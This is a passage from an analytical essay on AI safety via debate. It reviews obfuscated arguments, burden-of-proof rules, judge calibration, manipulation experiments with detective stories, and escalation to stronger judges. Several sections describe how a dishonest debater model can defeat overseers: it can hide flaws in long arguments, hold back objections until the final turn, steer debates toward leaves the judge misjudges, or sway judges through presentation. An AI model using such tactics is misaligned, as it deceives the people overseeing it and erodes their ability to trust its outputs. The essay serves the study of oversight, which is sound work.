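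Barnes saw two broad reasons for hope. One is that the problem may rarely arise in practice, either because obfuscated arguments are hard to construct for arbitrary claims or because there is usually a compact and stable argument for whatever the debaters know. She thought exceptions to the latter were easy to find, though they might be rare, and added that the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better with more independent lines of evidence. The other is that a protocol might be able to detect when the debaters would know which part of an argument contained a flaw, if there was one.

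Irving agreed. He said that later experiments on supervising AI systems had been too underpowered to detect the problem, and that he hoped for more experiments with people and for datasets designed to reveal it. Pfau also asked how often stable arguments can be found, and proposed a test. Two debaters see a textbook's proof of theorem X, and a judge who cannot see it has to decide whether it uses theorem Y. The dishonest debater can describe a different correct proof, so the honest one has to argue about which proof would be more natural. Pfau was unsure what independent evidence for that would look like.

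### When an undecided verdict is safe

Refusing to accept a true claim only makes debate less useful, provided nothing bad happens while the question stays open. *Learning with Rejection* gives two examples in which declining to answer is often acceptable. A medical system that is unsure of a diagnosis can call for more tests, and a telephone system can pass a caller to a human representative. Similarly, if two AI systems debate whether a change to a program is correct and the verdict is undecided, the old version can keep running until a programmer reviews the new one.

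This is no longer harmless if the change closes a security hole that attackers are already using. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a form of Chow's rule in which the cost of declining varies from case to case, so that the threshold falls as declining becomes more expensive. With the cost of a false acceptance still at 100, the same three judges reach these verdicts:

| Cost of an undecided verdict | Threshold | Judge at 0.5025 | Judge at 0.91 | Judge at 0.999 |
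|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | Undecided | Undecided | Accept |
| 10 | 0.90 | Undecided | Accept | Accept |
| 50 | 0.50 | Accept | Accept | Accept |

When waiting carries a loss of 10, the judge with 0.91 confidence accepts, at a true average loss of 49.75, so the rule no longer protects against moderate overconfidence. When waiting carries a loss of 50, even the well-informed judge accepts. This is the right decision because 49.75 is slightly less than 50, but the debate has contributed almost nothing to it.

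Some decisions cannot wait. Suppose a patient needs one of two drugs today, exactly one is right, and each debater recommends a different one. If either mistake carries a loss of 100, an undecided verdict leaves the doctor to toss a coin, with an average loss of 50. In Chow's terms *c* is then 0.5, so the two thresholds, *c* and 1 − *c*, are equal, which leaves no range for an undecided verdict. The doctor should give whichever drug is more likely to be right, however narrow the margin, so an obfuscated argument that moves the judge's probability for one drug from 0.45 to 0.55 changes the treatment.

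When a question has no default answer, unequal harms from the two possible mistakes can supply one. If wrongly giving the first drug does 100 times as much harm as wrongly giving the second, the doctor should give the second unless the probability that the first is right exceeds 100/101. This is the cautious rule, with the second drug as the default instead of waiting.

If a system's owners treat every claim that has not won as false, what they do when the judge is undecided depends on how the claim was worded. They will not release the system if Alice claimed that it is safe, but they will release it if she claimed that it is dangerous. The designers of a debate therefore have to decide in advance what will happen if a question stays undecided, rather than let the wording determine it.

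### The burden of proof and the critic who only doubts

In law and competitive debate, the burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, a May 2026 post by a former competitor, explains that the affirmative side carries this burden in American policy debate. If Alice carries it in AI debate, an argument that may be obfuscated leaves the question undecided. If Bob carries it, his objections count only when he can locate the flaw, so both honest and obfuscated arguments win.

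When the burden is on Alice, a dishonest Bob can use it to block true claims. Suppose her argument is sound and the catch rate is 0.999. A judge who starts at 0.5 should end at 0.999 and accept the claim. But if Bob persuades the judge that the catch rate is only 0.98, the judge ends at about 0.98, just short of the threshold, and the question stays undecided. Bob can do this without disputing any step of the argument, and the stricter the threshold, the less doubt he has to create. If he succeeds on every question, the judge does no better than one who holds no debates and accepts no claims.

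Bob can also exploit the order of speeches. The post on policy debate describes research in which models trained through self-play held back their best criticism until the final turn, when it could sway the judge without an answer. Policy debate guards against this by banning new arguments in the closing speeches and giving the last one to the affirmative side. In the comments, a researcher who works on AI debate suggested two remedies:

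- The judge could ignore any late objection that the critic had an earlier chance to raise.
- Either debater could give up some reward to buy another round.

Another commenter warned that extra roles and rules would make self-play harder to analyse. These remedies may help against late objections, but Bob can claim in his first speech that there is a flaw somewhere, and having the last word does not help Alice answer him.

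The burden could instead shift to Bob whenever the judge has good reason to expect that he would have found a flaw if there were one. But the judge would then need a reliable estimate of the catch rate, which is hard to get when an argument is obfuscated.

Li and colleagues avoid the need for that estimate by restricting what Bob may say. After Alice has divided her claim into subclaims and stated which are true, Bob cannot simply express a general doubt. He must either show that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the subclaims or choose one subclaim for further debate. In their example, a claim about statistical method counts as true if most published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 66 are correct and support the claim. She would have to be wrong about 17 of them to lose her majority, so Bob cannot call her argument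 fragile and has to pick a paper to debate. If she says that only 50 do, being wrong about one would overturn her conclusion, and Bob wins by pointing this out.

Bob calculates his objection from Alice's stated answers and the rule for combining them, so he can raise it without knowing which paper is bad, but he cannot make it up. An honest Alice always wins if her argument is robust and she knows the answers to her subclaims. But if exactly 50 papers support her claim and all of them are sound, she loses even though she is right. Because Bob has shown only that her argument is fragile, it would be safer to treat the result as undecided than as evidence for the opposite claim.

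### Which true claims are lost

Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this sensitivity with a number, ρ. If each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ times ε. ρ is 4 for a majority vote in which two thirds of the papers support the claim, and *n* for an argument that needs all *n* of its steps to hold.

The difference is large even when every step seems almost certain. If each of 100 steps has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is 63%. To be 99% sure of the whole argument, the judge would have to be about 99.99% sure of every step. With 30 steps, about the size of the half-finished honest trees that Barnes and Christiano drew, the judge would still have to be 99.97% sure of each one.

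In the example with 66 supporting papers, by contrast, the chance of losing the majority would be below one in a thousand even if each paper had an independent 10% chance of failing. But if many of the papers relied on the same faulty dataset, they could fail together, and the chance of losing the majority could be almost 40%.

A reader of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post asked what kind of claim might have no stable argument. Barnes answered that any structure in which errors can accumulate "is out", including a proof that needs every step to be correct. She added that stability trades off against compactness, because what matters is how quickly the debate yields evidence about which debater is dishonest. So a ten-step proof is not much of a problem, since the debaters can check all ten steps, but a claim is at risk if its argument is long and depends on every step.

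Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that their protocol should refuse such arguments because it cannot tell the true ones from the false ones. They also argue that people should be suspicious of any conclusion that depends very precisely on many imprecise judgements. That advice is reasonable for weighing drug studies, but less so for a long physics calculation, where a correct answer may depend on every line.

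A cleverer rule can't settle these arguments either if all it can do is ask the human judge questions. Li and colleagues prove a lower bound on how many questions any such rule needs. For a tree of 1,024 separate leaves that must all be true, a checker must examine at least 1,004 of them to be right 99% of the time.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest another possible approach for mathematical proofs. Debaters could write mathematical subclaims in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and keep debate for claims that rest on noisier evidence. They describe it as an optimistic hope that all relevant questions fall neatly into these two groups.

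Many practical claims fit neither group. To show that a large program has no exploitable flaw, Alice has to show that every part is free of one, and she may be unable to state all her reasons formally. She needs only one example to show that the program has such a flaw. A judge who leaves long, fragile arguments undecided will therefore accept warnings more readily than assurances of safety.

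## Whether judges are drawn to the false answer or left where they started

A Bayesian judge who knows that the catch rate is low will barely change their belief after a debate about an obfuscated argument. Real judges may be swayed more. An experimenter can test this by comparing judges who have read a debate with judges who answer the same question without one.

Suppose judges who see no debate pick the right one of two answers 50% of the time. If other judges are also right 50% of the time after a debate, they have learned nothing from the debaters, even though both debaters knew the answer. If they are right only 35% of the time, the debate has misled them.

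Average accuracy can hide the fact that debate misleads judges on some questions. If debate raises accuracy from 50% to 75% on half of the questions and lowers it to 25% on the other half, the average stays at 50%. Experimenters therefore have to compare results question by question, or at least separate the debates with obfuscated arguments from the rest.

### The physics debates

The debates in which Barnes and Christiano found obfuscated arguments lack this comparison. Barnes and Christiano first hired judges through an online platform, but the judgements were poor, partly because the judges were inattentive or reasoned badly. They then added a screening test, in which a judge had to answer all five critical reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong. Those who passed could follow an argument but would still find the debated problems hard. A third person,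 who never saw the debate, explained what the wording of a problem meant, to keep the debaters from arguing about definitions.

Barnes and Christiano published obfuscated arguments about three of the problems, which concerned an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. They saw no easy way to find the flaws other than looking at every claim. Their honest arguments were also hard to judge, because the debaters' probabilities for any leaf differed by at most about four percentage points.

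Such small gaps suggest that a careful judge would stay unsure, though a less careful one might side with whichever debater sounded more certain. Barnes and Christiano published the trees but not how often judges gave the wrong verdict, so their debates do not show which happened.

Their notes also describe more ordinary ways for the truth to lose. In one debate about icebergs, the honest debater would probably have lost if the judge had ruled on a particular claim, because the debater had not thought enough about which Wikipedia quotes would support it. In debates without a fixed structure, the dishonest debater could also be ambiguous or draw attention away from weak points, so it is unclear how much obfuscation helped beyond these tactics. A reader who asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws in the published arguments was told that nobody had tested this systematically,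 so some of the flaws may have been easier to find than the debaters thought.

### Debates about a text the judge cannot read

Later experiments did measure where judges started. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, the debaters had read a science fiction story that the judge had not. Each debater defended one of two answers to a question about the story and could show the judge short, verified quotes from it. In 91% of the debates, the judge initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. After debates between people, most of them from a university debating team, judges chose the right answer 84% of the time.

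The experiment also included consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one of the two answers and the judge asks questions. The adviser defends the false answer half of the time. With human advisers, judges were right in 74% of sessions. Advisers who defended the false answer deceived judges 40% of the time, so accuracy stayed above one half even in those sessions.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used questions from the same dataset but replaced the human debaters with language models. For the baseline, they gave judges only the question and the two answers.

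| Experiment | No debate | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, human debaters and judges | About 50% | 74% | 84% |
| The same, with GPT-4 as debater | About 50% | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues, human judges | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues, language models as judges | 48% | 54% | 76% |

In every row, debate moved judges towards the truth on average. Khan and colleagues also found that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, while more persuasive advisers made them less accurate.

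Accuracy alone makes the results look too good, however, because it ignores how far judges moved when they were wrong. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* also measures the information judges gained, as the base-2 logarithm of the final probability they assigned to the right answer divided by the initial one. A judge who goes from 50% to 95% on the right answer gains 0.93 bits, while one who goes from 50% to 95% on the wrong answer loses 3.32 bits. A judge who always ended at 95% and was right 78% of the time would therefore gain almost nothing on average. In the debates between copies of GPT-4, where judges were right 78% of the time, the average gain was 0.00 bits per round, compared with 0.09 in the debates between people.

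The wrong verdicts had little to do with flaws that nobody could locate. For the debates between people, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* lists the causes of each mistake, and a mistake can have several:

- In 46%, the honest debater failed to present important evidence.
- In 38%, the judge missed a clear argument from the honest debater.
- In 29%, the dishonest debater played on a false intuition of the judge's.
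- In 25%, the judge ended the debate after one round, before either debater could answer the other.

Only 4% of the mistakes came from debates that even an attentive judge would find hard to follow. With a single adviser, the most common cause, behind 52% of the mistakes, was that the judge could not get the key passage out of a dishonest adviser. Khan and colleagues found much the same. In debates, judges most often erred because the debater with the right answer made a weak case, usually by choosing poor quotes. With a single adviser, they most often erred because they failed to draw out the quotes that mattered.

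A better honest debater could have prevented many of these mistakes, because the evidence was in a story that the debater could reread. An honest debater facing an obfuscated argument has no such evidence to quote. Model judges also became less accurate when Khan and colleagues removed the verified quotes, because a debater with the false answer could then lie more easily.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* considers questions on which both debaters, playing as well as they can, produce arguments too complex for the judge. Its authors hope the judge would then remain uncertain instead of confidently believing the wrong answer, but their experiment did not test this.

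### What a better baseline changes

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended these experiments from reading comprehension to mathematics, coding, logic and questions involving images. The judges were language models weaker than the debaters. They were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every task when the adviser in consultancy argued for a randomly chosen answer.

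Kenton and colleagues also had judges answer directly, without help from another model. Comparing debate with this baseline shows whether the debate misled the judges. In consultancy, a judge who always believes the adviser will be right half of the time. If that judge would be right 70% of the time alone and 65% of the time after a debate, debate does better than consultancy but still makes the judge less accurate than having no help.

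*Confirmation bias* (2025) adds a more demanding baseline, simply accepting the model's answer. In its two studies, evaluators knew that the model was right most of the time but not always. The simple oversight methods the researchers tried brought no overall advantage. In the first study, however, arguments for both answers made evaluators more accurate on questions the model had got wrong. In the second, evaluators became more confident in the model's answers after researching online, even when the answers were wrong.

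*Confirmation bias* also reanalyses data from earlier work that had more optimistic results. Evaluators in that work probably did well partly because they knew things the models did not, an advantage that shrinks as models improve. Judges in the debates about stories lacked this advantage, since they could not know the plot, but they also had no reason to favour either answer at the start. An evaluator who knows that a system is usually right has a reason to favour its answer, and may stop looking for mistakes even when they would be easy to find.

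### Manipulated debates about detective stories

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether debaters can sway human judges through presentation alone. The study used four detective stories with known solutions. For each story, one language model accused the real culprit and another accused the innocent suspect whom readers had found most suspicious. The judges saw only the debate. Each side recounted the facts that suited it, made its accusation, then replied to the other side.

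Liu and colleagues rewrote one side's accusation and reply in one of four ways:

- Anchoring built the later arguments around the facts that the side had presented at the start.
- Verbosity added words and an extra supporting reason.
- Jargon made the argument sound legal or forensic.
- Fallacy used faulty reasoning, such as a straw man or a false dilemma.

Liu and colleagues made two versions of each rewrite for each side of each story, which gave 64 manipulated debates in addition to the four originals. They tested the rewrites on six language models acting as judges, and kept a rewrite only if it moved at least one judge towards the manipulated side and none away from it. Every manipulation they used had therefore already worked on at least one model.

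Four hundred people then judged one debate each and earned a 50-cent bonus if they identified the culprit. Liu and colleagues excluded two who failed a question about the story and 29 who read implausibly fast. Of the remaining 369 judges, 297 had read a manipulated debate.

The manipulations shifted verdicts towards the manipulated side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Judges sided with the manipulated debater about 59% of the time. The estimates for the four methods ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own.

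Overall accuracy was about 51% both with and without manipulation, because about half of the manipulations helped the truthful side. Liu and colleagues' totals imply that accuracy was about 60% when the manipulated speeches accused the culprit and about 43% when they accused the innocent suspect. Manipulation in favour of the false answer therefore pushed accuracy below both the 51% in the original debates and the 50% expected from guessing.

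Every judge read a debate, so the experiment has no baseline without one, but a judge who knew only the two suspects' names would presumably be right half of the time. In the original debates about two of the four stories, only 13 of 40 judges were right, when guessing would have produced about 20. Those two debates appear to have drawn judges to the false answer without any deliberate manipulation. In the original debates about the other two stories, 24 of 32 judges were right. Overall accuracy was therefore 51%, which on its own would suggest that the original debates merely left judges guessing.

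Liu and colleagues attribute this difference to speaking order, because the culprit's accuser spoke first in the first pair of stories and second in the other pair. But each story appeared in only one order, so the second pair may have been harder. Running every story in both orders would separate the two explanations.

The most confident judges did no better than the others. On a seven-point scale, 107 judges rated their confidence at 6 or 7, and fewer than half at those levels were right. In the manipulated debates, each extra point of confidence raised the odds of siding with the manipulated debater by an estimated 19%, though this was only just statistically significant. Accepting only confident verdicts would not have excluded these mistakes.

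The 88 judges who correctly named the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges. But they were no more accurate (52% against 51%), because distrusting a manipulated speech leads to a mistake whenever its accusation is true. Judges with more experience of debates or detective stories were no more accurate either.

Judges reached these wrong verdicts even though the flaws in the arguments could be found. An opponent can easily point out a straw man, but none did here because Liu and colleagues rewrote one side's speeches and left the other side's unchanged. Their experiment shows that presentation can sway a judge when nobody objects to it. It does not test debate's assumption that an opponent can correct the judge by objecting.

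Some judges also followed a false intuition. In a story about a stolen diamond necklace, heel marks were an important physical clue. Among the judges who explained their verdicts, 29 of the 34 who relied on physical evidence were right, compared with 2 of the 13 who reasoned from opportunity. Many of those 13 had noticed that a colonel had pockets large enough to hide the necklace.

### Errors that a debater can steer toward

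Random mistakes tend to cancel out when several judges vote, but systematic mistakes do not. Among the judges in the detective study who explained their verdicts, 72% were right about the easiest story and 29% about the hardest. If eleven judges with these accuracy rates voted independently, the majority would be right about 94% of the time on the easiest story and about 7% of the time on the hardest. Adding more judges would make a wrong verdict on the hardest story more likely.

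Model judges also repeat their mistakes. Khan and colleagues found that taking the majority of three verdicts from the same model removed 19% of its errors in debates, but more votes brought no further improvement. The judges they tested preferred longer arguments, even when they were lower in quality, and sometimes accepted unverified quotes despite instructions not to.

Systematic errors are especially harmful in debate because debaters influence which question the judge answers. Suppose a true claim rests on 1,024 true leaves and the judge would wrongly reject ten of them. A debate that followed a random path would reach one of the ten about 1% of the time. But if a dishonest Bob chooses the path and knows of even one of the ten, he can steer every debate on that claim to it and win. A dishonest Alice can likewise design a false argument so that its flaw lies in a leaf the judge will wrongly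 accept. Debaters trained against a judge may or may not learn to do this.

The theorems about debate do not cover such errors. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, point out that formal analyses of debate treat human judgements as defining the right answer. In their own protocol, a single model defends a claim and a person, who may make mistakes, checks parts of the argument. They prove a limit on the probability of accepting a false claim, whatever the model does. The proof requires bounds on how often a check lets a false claim pass and how often the person carries out a check incorrectly. A judge's average accuracy cannot supply the first bound, because a model could exploit cases where the judge does badly.

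In Zhang and colleagues' protocol, the checks that protect against false claims can also reject true ones, and each further check adds another chance of this. If a person handles each check correctly 98% of the time and the model always answers adequately, a true claim is guaranteed only about a 55% chance of passing 30 checks. Zhang and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which each judge saw a single step of an argument. Judgements of the steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

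These errors may be common in the very work people want AI to help with. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that alignment research involves many tasks without clear criteria for success, on which human judgement is systematically flawed. They expect its results to contain systematic errors that nobody detects. A longer version of the paper adds that debate may fail on such tasks because it has no good way to combine correlated evidence. If ten leaves all appeal to the same false intuition, the judge may count one mistake as ten independent reasons.

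### Letting the critic overrule the judge

In 2025, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) proposed a way to cope with such errors. Its paper *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a small share ε of questions, but that nobody knows in advance which ones. Bob may then replace the judge's answer on any questions he likes, up to that share.

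An honest Bob can use this power to correct a judge who would accept a false leaf, but a dishonest Bob can use it against a true claim, so Alice needs an argument that survives his changes. Suppose there are 10,000 equally likely questions and ε is 0.1%, which lets Bob change ten answers. If Alice's argument has 30 steps that must all hold, Bob can defeat her by changing one. If she relies instead on 66 supporting papers out of 99, she still has a majority after he removes ten.

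If the debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that withstands an ε share of errors. The proposal does not establish what happens when their computing power is limited, so it addresses mistakes by the judge but not flaws that the debaters cannot find.

The list of every answer Bob would change is far too long for him to write out. UK AISI suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start of the debate. Whenever the judge is about to answer a question, Cliff says whether to reject that answer and is then reset, so that his earlier replies cannot influence later ones. Sampling other questions shows whether Cliff rejects too many answers. However, Cliff may have to plan his rejections before he knows where the debate will go.

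The meaning of ε also depends on which questions researchers use to measure it. People who are wrong on one everyday question in a thousand may be wrong on most of the strange questions trained debaters ask. If the limit on Bob applies to the questions that arise in debates, he can correct only a few of these errors, but if it applies to everyday questions, he may be able to change too many answers. For example, with a million possible questions instead of 10,000, an ε of 0.1% lets him change 1,000 answers, enough to reverse the verdict on all 99 of Alice's papers.

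A commenter raised a similar objection using the question of whether a particular computer program ever stops. The questions relevant to one program are a tiny share of all questions about programs, so Bob could overturn the judge's answer to every relevant one. Alice could then win only if she had a proof that did not depend on the judge's answers.

The same commenter asked how anyone could measure ε when nobody knows the right answers. The reply offered two partial solutions. In some cases, larger teams with more time and expertise could produce better answers for comparison. Otherwise, researchers could raise ε until debates stop producing useful results, then lower it slightly. The second method gives about as much protection as possible while keeping debates useful, but the judge's real error rate may require more.

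## Whether a judge's confidence reveals a wrong verdict

Nobody knows in advance which questions a judge will get wrong, but the judge may be less sure about those. Allowing undecided verdicts helps only if it is, because a confidence threshold can stop only the wrong verdicts that the judge doubts. Such a threshold would have let through the mistakes of the most confident judges in the detective-story study.

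### Three ways to measure confidence

A judge is calibrated when its stated confidence matches the share of verdicts it gets right at that confidence. For example, a judge that gives ten verdicts at 80% confidence is calibrated at that level if eight are right, and overconfident if only six are.

The Brier score is the average squared gap between a judge's confidence and the outcome, where a right verdict counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower scores are better. A verdict given at 90% confidence has a squared gap of 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. A judge who always says 50% scores 0.25, so any higher score is worse than claiming no knowledge.

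The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures how well a judge's confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones. It is the probability that the judge is more confident in a randomly chosen right verdict than in a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Suppose a judge gives three right verdicts with 90%, 80% and 60% confidence, and a wrong one with 70%. Two of the three right verdicts rank above the wrong one, so the AUROC is 0.67. A value of 1 means every right verdict ranks above every wrong one, and 0.5 means confidence separates them no better than chance. Below 0.5, the judge tends to be more confident when wrong.

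A judge that reports 70% confidence in every verdict and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5. Any confidence threshold accepts either all of its verdicts or none of them.

### One hundred verdicts at two cut-offs

Suppose two judges each give 100 verdicts and use each confidence level equally often. One judge is calibrated, and the other is inverted, meaning that judge is wrong more often when more confident.

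| Stated confidence | Verdicts | Errors by the calibrated judge | Errors by the inverted judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40 | 4 | 16 |
| 70% | 30 | 9 | 9 |
| 50% | 30 | 15 | 3 |

Both judges are right 72 times and have an average confidence of 72%, so comparing the two averages would not reveal the difference. The calibrated judge has an AUROC of 0.72 and a Brier score of 0.17, compared with 0.34 and 0.27 for the inverted judge.

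Now suppose the rules leave every verdict below a confidence cut-off undecided.

| Judge | Cut-off | Verdicts left undecided | Right verdicts lost | Errors accepted | Share of accepted verdicts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | None | 0 | 0 | 28 | 28% |
| Calibrated | 60% | 30 | 15 | 13 | 19% |
| Calibrated | 80% | 60 | 36 | 4 | 10% |
| Inverted | None | 0 | 0 | 28 | 28% |
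| Inverted | 60% | 30 | 27 | 25 | 36% |
| Inverted | 80% | 60 | 48 | 16 | 40% |

A stricter cut-off makes the calibrated judge's accepted verdicts more reliable, but it also leaves many correct verdicts undecided. For the inverted judge, it makes the accepted verdicts less reliable. Accepted errors still fall from 28 to 16, but only because the rule accepts fewer verdicts overall. Leaving 60 verdicts undecided at random would have left about 11 accepted errors.

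When the AUROC is below 0.5, the hesitant verdicts are the ones most likely to be right, and the rule discards them first. Someone who knew this could accept only the hesitant verdicts, but finding it out requires a sample of similar questions with known answers.

### Controversial claims about COVID-19

Judges often have opinions before a debate starts. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half of whom accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and half were sceptical of it. They selected 121 claims from a collection that experts had checked against journal articles. They note that a correct general belief may not settle a specific claim. Someone who believes that masks work could still misjudge whether homemade cloth masks are less effective than surgical ones.

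Each judge first called a claim true or false and gave a confidence between 0 and 100. The judge could ask questions during three rounds of argument, then answered again. In the debates, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers, while in the comparison condition a single copy argued for an answer chosen at random. The models could cite reference sources in both conditions, and each condition had 448 sessions.

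| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% | 0.231 |
| Single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% | 0.335 |

Debate made judges more accurate and brought their confidence closer to the truth than a single adviser did. It raised accuracy by about seven points both for judges who accepted the consensus and for sceptical judges. With a single adviser, accuracy fell from 63.4% to about 56% among judges who accepted the consensus and rose from 59.3% to 64.3% among sceptical judges.

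But a Brier score of 0.231 is still poor. Judges would have scored 0.25 by saying 50% after every debate and about 0.21 by saying 70% every time, so their varying levels of confidence were less accurate than a fixed 70%. After hearing a single adviser, they scored worse than if they had always said 50%.

Judges were most overconfident when they claimed more than 80% confidence, both in debates and with a single adviser. These are the verdicts that an undecided rule accepts. Confidence also rose among judges with mainstream beliefs who were wrong both before and after, by 9.9% in debates and by 20.0% with a single adviser.

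Judges' confidence before the debate did not indicate whether their final verdict would be right either. Judges who started with confidence of 40% or below were right 76.7% of the time after a debate, compared with 70.7% for those who started at 70% or above.

### Human and model judges with false beliefs

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, compared people with language models as judges. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair, taking three turns apiece.

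One pair of statements concerned American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States banned the flights, which constrained an existing market. The false one was that it supported exploratory research and then concluded that the flights were not viable. Someone who believes nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft will tend to choose the false statement.

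Carro and colleagues first asked their human judges about the general topic and kept the numbers of well-informed and misinformed people roughly equal. They could not do this with the models, which already had most of the facts, so they wrote a true or a false general belief into each model's instructions. Before the debate, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the right statement 91% of the time with a true belief, 13% with a false one and about 85% with neither.

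| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Average confidence before and after |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% → 57.6% | 58.2 → 67.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, true belief | 91.4% → 93.4% | 86.6 → 82.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, false belief | 13.1% → 8.1% | 82.8 → 79.9 |

People became more accurate and more confident. Claude Sonnet 4 became less confident whether it was given a true belief or a false one, so the drop did not show which verdicts were likely to be wrong. It was almost always right when given a true belief. When given a false one, it was right about one time in twelve but still reported a confidence of about 80.

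Four other commercial models also became less confident after a debate when their instructions contained a belief. Without one, their confidence changed by less than a point. But when the researchers used several methods at once to give a false belief to Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, its confidence rose from 93.2 to 98.3 while its accuracy fell from 30.7% to 4.1%.

In further experiments, Carro and colleagues grouped model judges into panels of three or seven. After the debate but before panel members saw each other's views, the AUROC was between 0.83 and 0.89 for judges with a true belief and between 0.10 and 0.37 for those with a false one. An AUROC of 0.10 means that a right verdict carries more confidence than a wrong one only about 10% of the time.

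Both results arise because the models were more confident in answers that matched the belief in their instructions. Those answers were usually right when the belief was true and usually wrong when it was false. In a statistical model that separated the two effects, matching the belief added 10.0 points of confidence and being right added only 3.5. The high AUROC is therefore weak evidence that the models could detect their own mistakes.

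Inverted confidence also undermines the purpose of debate. A model told that supersonic aircraft do not exist will confidently choose the false statement about American policy. If the debate changes its verdict, the model will probably be less confident in the right answer than it was in the wrong one. A confidence cut-off then discards the corrected verdict and keeps the ones the debate failed to correct.

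These induced beliefs may differ from real ones. Carro and colleagues instructed each model to answer from the assigned perspective, but to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. They acknowledge that the models may have been balancing conflicting instructions rather than revising a belief.

A confidence cut-off did help with human judges. The researchers pooled the judges from their ordinary debates with those who would later discuss their verdicts in groups, and measured accuracy before any discussion. Accuracy was 61.3% without a cut-off, 74.0% for verdicts with a confidence of at least 75, and 75.0% for those with a confidence of at least 85.

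Only 27.6% of the verdicts met the stricter cut-off. It reduced accepted errors from about 39 to 7 per 100 verdicts, but left about 41 correct verdicts undecided. A quarter of the accepted verdicts were still wrong, far more than the 1% that a cautious limit on errors would allow. Raising the cut-off from 75 to 85 barely changed accuracy.

The evidence is less clear on whether false beliefs also invert human confidence. In the ordinary debates, misinformed people ended up slightly more confident than well-informed ones (69.6 against 66.2), although they were right 44% of the time and the well-informed 70%. But in the pool of 216 judges used to study voting, the well-informed were more confident (69.3 against 65.8).

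Rising confidence during the session was not a sign of accuracy either. People who heard a single adviser gained the most confidence, from 57.4 to 73.4, while their accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

### Passing doubtful verdicts to a stronger judge

When a judge is unsure of its verdict, a stronger judge can decide instead. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, though not on debates. Their first judge was JEV, a cheap commercial model that returns a verdict and a probability for each possible answer but gives no reasoning. In the main test, JEV judged which of two responses to a prompt was better. If its confidence was at least 0.9, its verdict stood. Otherwise GPT-6 Astra, a slower and more expensive model, judged the pair without seeing JEV's verdict.

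The researchers fixed this threshold before they looked at the results for 1,610 test pairs. JEV passed 31.5% of the pairs to GPT-6, and those pairs contained 85% of JEV's errors. JEV alone was right on 90.9% of all pairs, so it made about 147 errors. About 22 of these were among the verdicts it kept, which is about 2% of those verdicts. Together, the two models were right on 93.4% of the pairs and cost about 41% as much as GPT-6 alone, which was right on 92.5%.

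Escalation can't correct an error that both judges make. On 350 difficult pairs testing knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, JEV made 75 errors. GPT-6 made 15 of the same errors, so even sending every pair to GPT-6 would have left a fifth of JEV's errors uncorrected.

The overlap can be much larger. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had JEV and three inexpensive language models grade text against written criteria. The language models repeated 96.0% of JEV's most confident errors, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. Passing JEV's least confident verdicts to one of these models improved on the best single judge by at most 2.7 points, even when the researchers chose the confidence threshold in hindsight. They concluded that such escalation mainly saves money.

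Two differences help explain the gap between the studies. GPT-6 was far better than JEV at the difficult pairs, whereas Rao and Callison-Burch's inexpensive models were often no more accurate than JEV. Rao and Callison-Burch also used human ratings to measure error, and those ratings may have followed conventions missing from the written criteria. If so, all the models would seem to make the same mistakes.

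JEV's confidence was less useful when the wrong answer was persuasive. Li and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.84 when right and wrong answers were written in a similar style, and 0.76 when the wrong answer was more elaborate. Among verdicts with a confidence between 0.90 and 0.95, JEV was wrong on 26 of 151 pairs with an elaborate wrong answer, compared with 7 of 136 pairs in matching styles. On general responses with no reference text, it was right only 53.5% of the time, although its average confidence was 0.91, and its AUROC was 0.498, which is about chance. A dishonest debater trained to win has an incentive to write persuasive wrong answers.

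Debate also often lacks a stronger judge to escalate to. A larger team or more time could help with an ordinary mistake, but even a stronger judge may well miss the flaw in an obfuscated argument.

### Confidence in arguments that nobody can refute

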